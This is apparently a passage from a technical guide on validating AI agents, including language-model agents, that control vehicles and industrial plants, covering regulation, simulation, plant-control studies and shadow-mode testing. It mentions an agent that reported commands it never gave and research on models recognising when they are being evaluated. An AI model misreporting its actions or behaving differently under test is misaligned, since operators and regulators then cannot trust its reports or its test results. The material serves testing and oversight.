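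On 5 August 2026 the union Teamsters California (2026) announced a lawsuit asking a court in Alameda County to have the rules for heavy trucks repealed. California agencies must carry out a detailed economic assessment when a rule's costs or benefits exceed $50 million in a year, and the union mainly argues that the DMV avoided this by using a process meant for smaller changes. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the union put the first-year cost at more than $280 million. The DMV declined to comment on the case. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco disputed that the department had rushed, since it had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions.

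The truck developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first heavy-duty test permits within days of the lawsuit (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Testers can rely on the rules for now, but they may not last. Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the heavy-duty rules, and Covington thinks federal law may override some of the design requirements. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate rules from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

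A California law signed in September 2026 will also require autonomous vehicle manufacturers to have local technicians who can attend incidents, and to notify local governments when a whole fleet fails. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

### How Cruise lost its permits

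California used its earlier rules against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

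Pulling over is often a sensible response to a crash, but here the software selected the wrong minimal risk condition because it had not located the woman.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed it out. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

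In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Before a live test, a team should decide who will report any incident. If one occurs, the team should give the authorities the complete recording and a written account of everything the agent did, including after the first impact. California's current rules require a vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the disputed movement came after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have missed the most important part of the incident.

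### The UN rules of June 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. There are two versions. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) is a technical regulation that countries with other systems, such as the United States, can build into their own law. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.)

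Both require evidence about the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer must have a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and auditors must examine it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* also reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

To support that claim, the manufacturer combines simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The simulator must meet credibility criteria. To check this, a company might drive a manoeuvre on a track, reproduce it in the simulator and compare the braking distances. If the distances differ widely, thousands of successful simulated runs would be poor evidence for the claim.

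The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report on their performance. According to records of the forum's meetings, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and this monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That approach suits a technology that can be trained to pass known tests and whose failures nobody can list in advance. But it makes approval depend on how well the auditors understand the system and how honestly the manufacturer reports.

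A team still needs permission under national or local law to run a trial on a public road. The UN rules mainly affect which evidence the team should collect during the trial. A company that hopes to sell the vehicle later could record its trials in a form it can also use to check the simulator.

### Real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out how a company may run such tests on "high-risk" AI outside a regulatory sandbox, a test environment that an authority supervises.

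In its original 2024 text, the article applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Most of these affect decisions about people, such as hiring or access to credit. The entry relevant to physical equipment covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that only reduces a heating network's fuel bill is probably outside this category, and so is the pharmacy's agent. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own laws.

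If Article 60 applies, the company submits a written test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

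Two of these conditions fit physical systems badly. Consent covers people who participate in the test, and it isn't clear whether that includes someone who merely walks past a machine. The company must also make sure that people can reverse and disregard the AI's decisions. This is possible when an AI rejects a job application, which an employer can reconsider, but not when an agent opens a valve and water drains from a tank. The best way to meet this condition is probably to limit the agent to actions whose effects an operator can undo in time.

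In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending real-world testing to AI in more kinds of regulated products, and the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Older guides may give the wrong scope or dates, so anyone planning a test should work from the amended text.

### Process plants

In a process plant, an AI trial usually goes through management of change, the same procedure used for a new pump or a different catalyst. In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires this procedure for processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The EU imposes similar duties on sites where a major accident could happen.

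OSHA's standard covers every change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures except a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the same design specification as the old one. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before the change starts.

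The standard's non-binding appendix lists experimentation among the sources of change. Under its guidance, operators may adjust a process freely within its established limits but need a review to go outside them. An agent would have the same freedom, but connecting it to the controls is almost certainly a change that needs review, even if it will only ever choose permitted setpoints.

Short trials need the same care. The appendix says that temporary changes have caused several catastrophes, and it recommends a time limit so that they do not become permanent unnoticed. When the change ends, the plant has to return to its original condition. For an AI trial, that means switching the agent off, removing its login and network connection, and restoring any alarm settings that engineers changed for it.

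The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 adds advice specific to AI, but it is not law. It encourages plant operators to make suppliers disclose where their products contain AI. Without that disclosure, a routine software update could introduce an agent that no one at the plant has reviewed.

### Aviation and nuclear power

US aviation rules control both the aircraft and where it flies. Developers can get an experimental certificate for research flights, but they may not carry passengers or cargo for payment under it. Test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Road testers can rarely keep to similarly empty areas, because an empty road lacks most of the conditions they need to test.

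The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a rule on changes, tests and experiments at nuclear plants. A plant's operator first checks whether the test would use equipment in a way that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. If so, the operator needs the commission's approval when the test meets any of several criteria, for example if it would more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident or could create a type of accident that the analysis never considered. It is hard to see how an operator could rule that out for an agent with free control of important equipment, but an agent that only advises staff would be much easier to justify.

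### What each regime approves

| Setting | What needs approval | Who approves it | What it leaves open for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California roads | Each stage of testing, then deployment | The DMV | A new model needs no permit modification |
| UN vehicle rules | The vehicle, with evidence about its manufacturer | National authorities, where they approve vehicle types | The rules cover only driving |
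| EU AI Act, Article 60 | The test and its plan | The market surveillance authority | Many agents in buildings and factories fall outside it |
| US process plants | The change to the plant | The operator, subject to OSHA inspection | A new model version may or may not count as a change |
| US aviation | The aircraft and the conditions of its test flights | The aviation regulator | The limits on place and passengers do not address what the agent may decide |
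| US nuclear plants | Tests beyond the safety analysis | The operator, or the commission if a criterion applies | An agent's possible actions may be too varied to analyse in advance |

Almost nothing in these rules is specific to an agent that reads and writes text, and they don't define when a language model has become a different agent. Its supplier may replace the model without changing its name, or an engineer may rewrite its instructions. Either could alter the agent's behaviour more than a new pump alters a plant, yet neither looks like a modification to equipment. A language model rarely has a design specification precise enough to show that a new version is a replacement in kind. The safest course is to treat a new model version, a change to its instructions or access to another software tool as a change that needs review, and to ask the supplier to keep the version fixed during the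 trial.

These regimes also depend on accurate reports from the operator. A team that bases its incident report on the agent's account could unintentionally mislead a regulator, because an agent may report commands it never gave, as one did in Joo and Kim's trial. The record should come from the command filter and the plant's sensors, with the agent's account stored separately for comparison.

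## Gathering evidence before the agent meets the real system

A team can learn a lot about its agent before connecting it to the real system, often while still waiting for permission. Each offline method keeps part of the real system and replaces the rest with software or a recording. The team needs to know what each method leaves out, because the method can't reveal problems there.

| Method | What stays real | What is missing or simulated | Example |
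|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent | The equipment and its surroundings | The agent sets the temperature of a cold store that exists only in software |
| Replay of recorded data | The sensor readings, with their noise and gaps | The effects of the agent's actions | The agent reads last month's temperature log and proposes setpoints |
| Real hardware on a simulated plant | The controller, its network and its delays | The physical process | A real refrigeration controller cools a simulated store |
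| Real vehicle on a closed track with virtual traffic | The vehicle, its brakes and the road surface | The other road users | A real car brakes for a simulated pedestrian |

The third method is hardware-in-the-loop testing. For the pharmacy's cold store, engineers would connect a spare refrigeration controller to a computer that calculates the store's temperature and sends it to the controller as if it came from a sensor. The controller switches its compressor output on or off, and the computer calculates the next temperature. Meanwhile, the agent sends setpoints over the same kind of network the hospital uses. This test could reveal that the controller rounds 5.5 °C down to 5 °C, but not whether cold air collects around the vials near the fan.

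In a virtual traffic test, a real car on an empty track reports its position to a simulator. The simulator places other road users around it and passes them to the car's software as if the sensors had detected them. A simulated pedestrian can step out hundreds of times without anyone getting hurt, and the car must stop using its real brakes and tyres. But the test bypasses the cameras, so it doesn't show whether the car would detect a real pedestrian.

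### Steering networks in open and closed loop

Replay takes few resources, but it can't show the consequences of an agent's decisions. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In the offline test, each network proposed a steering angle for every image in a prepared sequence and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered a simulated car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

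The offline and closed-loop tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the 90 scenarios, depending on the network. In nearly all of these disagreements, the network passed offline but failed in closed loop. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree, but small errors accumulated until the car had drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

In closed loop, each network failed 75 to 80% of the scenarios it had passed offline. Across the three networks, 74 of the 76 offline failures were also closed-loop failures. Offline testing therefore seems useful mainly for rejecting agents before they reach a harder test. Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, but found none that predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with a probability above 71%.

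The closed-loop tests ran in a simulator, so they compare two offline methods and don't show how the networks would drive on a road. Whether the results would hold there depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

### Checking the simulator

To check a simulator, a team runs the same cases in the simulator and on the real system, from the same starting conditions, and compares the results. Before a live test, the team has no runs of its own agent on the real system, so it can use runs of the existing controller, a similar agent already operating elsewhere, or its own agent on spare equipment. The existing controller alone provides weak evidence. Lademann and colleagues' simulator closely matched their factory's energy use but still overestimated their agent's performance. An agent may also take the plant into conditions that the existing controller avoided, where nobody has checked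 the simulator.

Teams should compare success rates, the ranking of agents, and the kinds of failure. These resemble the goals that *GigaWorld-1* (2026) sets for evaluating robots in simulation.

Success rates matter if the team wants a figure for its risk estimate. Researchers often report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a straight rising line. Suppose three agents succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real trials, and in 50%, 65% and 80% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, but the simulator overstates the worst agent's success rate by 30 percentage points. A team judging whether an agent is safe enough should also look at the size and direction of the simulator's errors.

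Ranking matters if the team only wants to pick the best of several agents. The Spearman correlation compares the two orderings. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, takes account of how costly a wrong ordering is. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains it, one finds for each agent the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in score among them, and averages over all agents:

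$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s real score and $N$ is the number of agents. Ranking two agents in the wrong order adds almost nothing if their real scores are close, but a lot if they are far apart.

### How well robot simulators predict real trials

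*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulated and real results. It tested five robot policies on nine tabletop tasks, varying the image quality and lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects. It ran 11,800 trials across three simulators and 1,115 on real robots. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70.

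The results behind these averages vary widely. One simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when the images changed. With only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. There were also only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change. Four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%, so the results are much more reliable when averaged over the nine tasks.

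The simulators also differed in what made policies fail. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and changes to the images hurt it least. REALM, the simulator with the best ranking, reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most, so a team relying on it could end up fixing the wrong weakness.

Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised the simulator's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, probably because its graphics were no longer unfamiliar to them. The researchers warn that too much of this training can hide how well a policy generalises. The simulator also then scores a modified copy of the policy, which the team shouldn't confuse with the one it plans to run.

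Some results look better, such as the Pearson correlation of 0.91 that *WorldComposer* (2026) reports for several policies on three tasks. Before relying on such a figure, a team should check that its task and conditions resemble those under which it was measured.

### World models

Building a conventional simulator takes a lot of work, so robotics researchers increasingly use world models, which are neural networks that predict the next camera image from the robot's actions. The policy acts on each predicted image, and the world model then predicts the next one. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced a public comparison of eight policies in 100 hours of GPU computing, and its ranking closely matched the one from real robots.

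*AnyRank* (2026) tested another world model on seven policies, using data from the same public comparison, and reported less encouraging results. The overall correlation was high, but much of it came from one policy that stood apart from the rest, and the model gave no strong ranking of the other six. Twenty real trials per policy didn't rank them well either, so part of the difficulty is that the policies perform similarly and the samples are small. *RoboWorld* also found that its agreement with the real results improved as it ran more trials.

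World models tend to overestimate how well a policy performs. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies started from the same 20 positions per task in the real world and in the world model. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, but the world model's were slightly higher, even though the starting positions resembled its training data. *DreamTrue* (2026) attributes the problem in other models to predicted videos that show failed grasps as successes. On a straight line fitted to those models' scores, a policy that never succeeds would get a success rate of about 9%. *DreamTrue* cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but it measured that error against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

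A world model can also predict the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a cloth and drops it. In the world model's version, the robot reaches for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but the first calls for a better grip and the second for better planning. On one set of tasks, seven world models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. All seven, including the one that tracked overall success best, were poor at showing which policies tended to fail at which stage.

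Zhang and colleagues picked pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped, for example because an object had moved slightly. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. This is the most worrying result for a live test, because a team that set its safe operating limits from such a model could easily set them too wide. The 95.2% figure again comes from comparisons with a conventional simulator, although the benchmark also includes 400 trials on a real humanoid robot.

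### The Tennessee Eastman study

Chemical engineers have compared controllers since 1993 on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulator derived from an industrial plant. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used it to test whether a language model could take over when something goes wrong and the ordinary control loops can't correct it.

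The model acted above those loops and could not move valves directly. An alarm or a periodic check prompted it to identify the likely fault and choose one action. It could change a setpoint, switch on one of two protective functions, start a prepared procedure such as a production cut, shut the plant down in an orderly way, or do nothing. A program checked each proposal against fixed limits and also simulated the next six hours for setpoint changes and protective functions.

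The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. In five scenarios, the right response was to do nothing. In another five, the reactor pressure always rose under the basic control until the plant shut down automatically. The last three required a product grade that the basic control couldn't reach. An episode counted as a success if the plant stayed within its hard limits for 48 hours without shutting down.

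| Configuration | Failures in 39 episodes |
|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 15 |
| Engineered controller with both protective functions on | 0 |
| Scripted rule table | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 |

The rule table kept the plant within its limits as often as the best models did, which changes how one should read the model's result. The table was a short list of standard responses to alarms, such as cutting production when the pressure is critical and switching on the protective functions if an alarm persists. The basic control failed because Alhazmi had turned off the two protective functions, which both the rule table and the models could turn back on.

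The model did much better at diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the true fault in all 15 episodes that would otherwise have tripped the plant, while the rule table did so in 2. The scoring was generous because a correct answer at any point in the episode counted, and final diagnoses were less accurate. Still, a correct diagnosis would help a maintenance crew even if a simpler program handled the emergency.

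Alhazmi also reran the best configuration without the checks. It still succeeded in all 39 episodes, which Alhazmi takes as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. That seems right, but it also means the experiment hardly tested the checks. In the main run with this model, the six-hour simulation never blocked anything, and the fixed limits blocked only three proposals.

The failures of the other configurations are more informative about the checks. In one, GLM-5.2 mistook a harmless disturbance for a serious fault and kept intervening until a vessel drained and the plant tripped. Each action had passed the checks individually, but together they caused the trip. Across all four configurations, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only the GLM-5.2 episode ended in a trip, but on a real plant needless changes could also waste product or distract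 operators.

The information given to the model also affected the results. In one scenario, Sonnet-5 did not act on a request for a lower product grade in any of three runs. When Alhazmi added a line to the status report showing the gap between the requested and actual grade, the model corrected the problem every time. A team could fix such an omission offline with little effort, then try new scenarios to look for others.

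### What the result permits on a real plant

The agent had no failures in 15 simulated emergencies, but that is a small sample. If the episodes were independent, the true failure rate in the simulator could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. They weren't fully independent, because they were five scenarios repeated with different noise, so they provide weaker evidence than 15 independent episodes would.

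The real plant adds problems the study left out. Alhazmi did not simulate faulty sensors or stuck valves, and the existing protective functions could handle every emergency in the study. The model's decisions always took effect after three simulated minutes, however long the actual model call took. Alhazmi does not claim a formal safety guarantee and leaves the safety instrumented system in place.

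The study would support connecting such a model to a real plant in shadow mode, or perhaps letting it suggest diagnoses to operators, but not giving it control. Based on the study, a team that only wants to avoid trips has more reason to install the missing protective functions than a language model.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a harder test, using a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The 20 scenarios include failed pumps, leaks and a faulty pressure sensor, sometimes several at once. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With an agent and some form of check on each of its actions, that number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models they tried.

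The same three models stopped the plant 7 times when the only check was whether a command was valid, so the additional checks made little difference to them. The checks mattered more for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It stopped the plant 13 times without them, 7 times when a program required evidence and the correct procedure for each action, and 15 times when a second call to the same model reviewed the proposals. Testing actions on a digital twin also reduced stops from 9 to 5 for GPT-5 nano, one of the larger models, when it could intervene every five minutes.

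In one run without checks, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which made the drum drain faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, half the time it would have taken with no agent.

A success rate from a simulator means little without a list of the scenarios tested. The contrast with Alhazmi's perfect scores probably reflects differences in the scenarios more than in the models. Alhazmi chose emergencies that a known controller could survive. In four of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and no single permitted action that they evaluated could keep the plant within safe limits.

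*OperAItor* also paused the simulated clock while the agent computed each decision. After one pump failure, the plant had less than seven minutes before it shut down. With the digital twin checking its actions, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) per decision on the researchers' own hardware. On a real plant, the decision might come too late to prevent the shutdown. Each case ran only once, and the digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, which is impossible for a real plant.

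### Simulating each change before it goes live

After the agent is connected, a simulator can still serve as a test that every proposed change must pass. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for machines that pull a thin film from one roll to another, where the wrong tension makes the film wrinkle or tear. Language-model agents build a simulation from the machine's past data, choose a controller and then adjust its settings.

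A new setting reaches the machine only if, in simulation, the motor commands stay within their limits and don't change too abruptly, performance improves, and the error stays tolerable even if the simulation's physical parameters are somewhat wrong. If any condition fails, the agent has to revise its proposal. Once a setting is running on the machine, the agent compares the machine's response with the prediction, and the cycle repeats. After two rounds, the typical tension error had fallen from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard advanced controller.

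The "real" machine in these experiments was a second simulation with different parameters, although the abstract describes a laboratory-scale system. The researchers list hardware tests as future work. Both simulations used the same equations and assumed that the film never slips on the rollers, so the test shows that the method can cope with a wrong friction value, but not how it would handle behavior that the equations leave out, such as slipping.

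Alhazmi's study illustrates that danger. The six-hour simulation had no information about which disturbance was affecting the plant, so actions could pass the simulation and later contribute to a trip. Xia (2026) also lists dependence on precise digital models among the limitations of such designs in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. A sensible precaution is to compare the simulator's recent predictions with the actual readings before each change. If the cold store has been a degree warmer than predicted for the past hour, perhaps because someone has wedged the door open, the simulator shouldn't be used to approve any changes.

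### Concentrating rare events

Ordinary simulated operation, like ordinary real operation, is mostly uneventful. Accelerated testing makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the events in run $i$ in normal traffic and $Q(x_i)$ their probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

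where $c_i$ is 1 if the run ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the tester makes it happen on half of the test trips. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 test trips produce 20 such crashes, the estimate is 20 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or four crashes per million trips. A thousand ordinary trips would probably include no dangerous cut-ins.

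Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move when it would be most revealing. To make the training manageable, they removed uneventful moments from the data. They also used the method on test tracks with a real automated car surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that it sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

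This faster method's estimate depends on how common the tester assumes dangerous events to be. If dangerous cut-ins are really ten times as common as assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any dangers missing from the simulator. The method concentrates runs near the boundary between success and failure, where Zhang and colleagues found world models least trustworthy. A team should therefore repeat some of the most dangerous cases on a track or a bench to see whether the results match.

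### Agents that recognise a test

Even a faithful simulator can give misleading results if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

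That study used conversations and software tasks, so a plant operator can't infer from it how often a model would recognise a simulated plant. Neither Alhazmi nor Vyas and Mercangöz report measuring this. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently in it, but it could be more careful because it expects to be graded, or take more risks because nothing real can break.

The layout and limits of the Tennessee Eastman process have been in print for decades, so they are likely to be in the model's training data. The control strategy that Alhazmi used for comparison has been in print for decades too, and the training data may also include it, although Alhazmi left it out of the model's instructions. The model's good decisions could therefore depend on published material about this plant, and might not carry over to a plant that nobody has written about.

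A team can look for both problems by running the same episodes in two versions. The first uses the unmodified simulator. The second uses equipment names from the real site, adds noise and gaps taken from the site's sensor logs, and removes words such as "simulation" from the instructions. If the cold-store agent asks for 7 °C in the first version and stays near 5 °C in the second, the team can't assume that either result predicts what the agent will do with real medicine.

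## Running the agent on live data without giving it control

After the offline tests, the agent can run in shadow mode. In the pharmacy's cold store, a language model could read the temperature and the electricity price every 15 minutes for a month and log the setpoints it would choose, while staff continue to control the store as before. Advisory mode usually comes next, in which staff would also see the model's proposed setpoints and could act on them.

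Live data contains events that nobody thought to simulate. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which proposes a read-only shadow mode for agents that schedule factory work, gives temporary maintenance, shift changes, human overrides and communication delays as examples. Shadow runs can also reveal problems that depend on live timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied agents such as robots. In its experiments, sandbox tests missed every case in which a component's repeated attempts at an action became unstable, while shadow runs reliably found them. Sandbox tests are still needed, because they caught every case of poorer recovery from faults.

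### The procedure

The team starts with a read-only data feed and then has to prove that the agent has no way to send a command. Engineers should list every tool, password and network route the agent has and remove any that could change something outside the log, because telling a language model not to change anything doesn't prove that it can't. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes shadow mode for such agents as running on real inputs with all side effects blocked. Blocking setpoint changes alone is not enough, because an agent that can email the duty pharmacist could still lead them to change the store's temperature.

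The engineers should then try to get past their own barrier. They can use the agent's account to send a setpoint change to a spare controller on the same kind of connection and confirm that the change doesn't go through. During the run, they can check that every change on the live controller was made by a known person.

The software should record when the sensor took each reading, when the agent received it and when the agent answered, together with the model version. CISA recommends logging inputs, outputs and timestamps, and giving the AI an identity distinct from any person or ordinary machine. The timestamps show whether the agent's decision would have arrived in time and whether the agent made it before seeing what the operator did. An agent that saw the operator's action first could score well by copying it.

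Deciding what to tell the agent is awkward. If it believes its commands are real, it will request 5.5 °C, read back 5 °C, and perhaps keep repeating the request. If the team tells it that its commands have no effect, it may behave differently than it would with control. One compromise is to tell it, truthfully, that another operator may override its settings.

The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same readings to the learned policy and the production controller and records both actions so that the team can compare them. The overall agreement rate can be misleading. If staff leave the setpoint alone in 95% of the intervals, an agent that never proposes a change agrees with them 95% of the time. The team learns more from the intervals in which staff changed the setpoint or the agent proposed a change.

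Experts then review the disagreements, preferably without knowing which action was the agent's. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) gave a handful of experienced air traffic controllers identical advice that was said to come from either a colleague or a machine. The controllers rated the "human" advice as slightly safer.

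When the agent and the present operator disagree, either may be wrong. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* distinguishes between agent failures, constraints that the test environment left out, and evidence too ambiguous for a verdict. A team that blames the agent for every mismatch will miss the errors in its own simulator.

| Disagreement in the cold store | What the reviewers find | What the team does |
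|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses 7 °C just before a delivery, and staff choose 4 °C | The agent had the delivery times and ignored them | Corrects the agent and repeats the run |
| The agent chooses 5 °C, and staff hold 3.5 °C all afternoon | A technician had switched off a fan, which no sensor reports | Adds the fan to the data feed and the simulator |
| The agent lowers the setpoint at 2 a.m., and staff do nothing | The air had reached 7.2 °C and nobody had noticed | Counts the decision in the agent's favour |
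| The agent chooses 6 °C, and staff keep 5 °C | Both look safe, and nobody can tell which would have cost less | Leaves the question for a live test |

Shadow mode can also cover just part of an agent. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a neural network steered a real car at up to 15 km/h in the first tests. The components that had scored the network's behaviour during training ran in shadow mode, so that the researchers could check whether the components' risk estimates made sense on a real road.

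### How reading can disturb equipment

An agent without control can still interfere with a plant by requesting data from it. An old PLC may have little capacity to answer requests while running its control program. Suppose the PLC can answer 20 requests a second and the operators' screens already use 15. An agent that requests 50 readings every five seconds adds 10 a second, so the screens start to lag behind the process.

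NIST notes that a loss of network communication can trigger equipment's fail-safe response, so a data feed that clogs the network could shut down the process it is supposed to observe. CISA's fictional example of a generator maintenance system requires data collection to stay within 80% of network bandwidth.

Security vendors disagree about how dangerous it is to query controllers directly. *Disrupt OT Attack Vectors in the New Era of Distrust* (2021), a white paper that promotes the practice, reports that some vendors avoid it as "too dangerous" but calls it safe if done correctly. A shadow test can mostly avoid direct queries, because many plants already copy their readings to a database that the agent can read instead.

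CISA prefers that the plant push data out, so that the AI system has no lasting access to the plant's network. When data has to cross into a business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer and an audited staging area. A hardware one-way link can have only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so the agent can't overload the controller with requests or send it commands through this link.

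Separate sensors are another option. NIST mentions devices that only monitor a process and barely affect its controls. In the cold store, a battery-powered thermometer with its own radio link would work and cost far less than a one-way gateway.

These arrangements make the test somewhat less realistic. A database may store averages or drop small changes, so the agent sees smoother readings than the controller does. With a one-way link, the agent can't ask for a missing value. The agent may also use a different connection once it has control, which the team will have to test separately.

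### Why later readings stop being relevant

The main limitation of shadow mode is that it runs in open loop, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. This can make a bad agent look sensible, as in the earlier heater example, or a good agent look bad, as the example of a braking car shows.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 120 metres behind a stationary queue. The agent in shadow mode would start braking now, at a gentle 2 m/s², and stop 20 metres short of the queue. The human driver waits two seconds before braking. By then the agent's car would have been 84 metres from the queue at 16 m/s, but the real car is 80 metres away and still doing 20 m/s. To stop at the same place, the agent would now have to brake at about 3.3 m/s², so the log records harder braking than the agent would have used in control. Every later frame also differs from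 what the agent would have seen in control, because the real car did not brake when the agent would have.

The error can also hide a bad agent, because shadow mode tests it only in situations that a competent driver has already made safe. For example, an agent that starts braking only 40 metres from the queue would need to brake at nearly 6 m/s² to stop five metres short if it were driving at 20 m/s. In shadow mode, the human has already slowed the car to about 14 m/s by that point, so the agent only needs to command a comfortable stop.

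The first decision on which the agent and the operator differ is usually the fairest one to judge. After that, the team has to allow for the growing difference between the real state and the one the agent would have created. This difference may stay small for a while in a cold store that takes hours to warm, but on a road it matters within seconds.

### Silent tests in customers' cars

In *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) proposed running self-driving software in customers' cars. The software would read the sensors, but the car would ignore its output. Showing statistically that such software is safer than human drivers could take hundreds of millions of test kilometres, and customers already drive billions every year.

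Koenig and colleagues proposed to close the loop afterwards, in four steps. First, a computer combines the sensor data into a model of the scene, using later measurements to improve its model of earlier moments. It then works out from the recording what each surrounding driver intended to do, such as change lanes. Next, the software drives in a simulation that starts from the real scene, and the simulated surrounding drivers react in line with those intentions. Finally, the developers check the simulated drive for mistakes and count the distance driven safely. Koenig and colleagues presented results for identifying intentions and for judging how critical a situation was.

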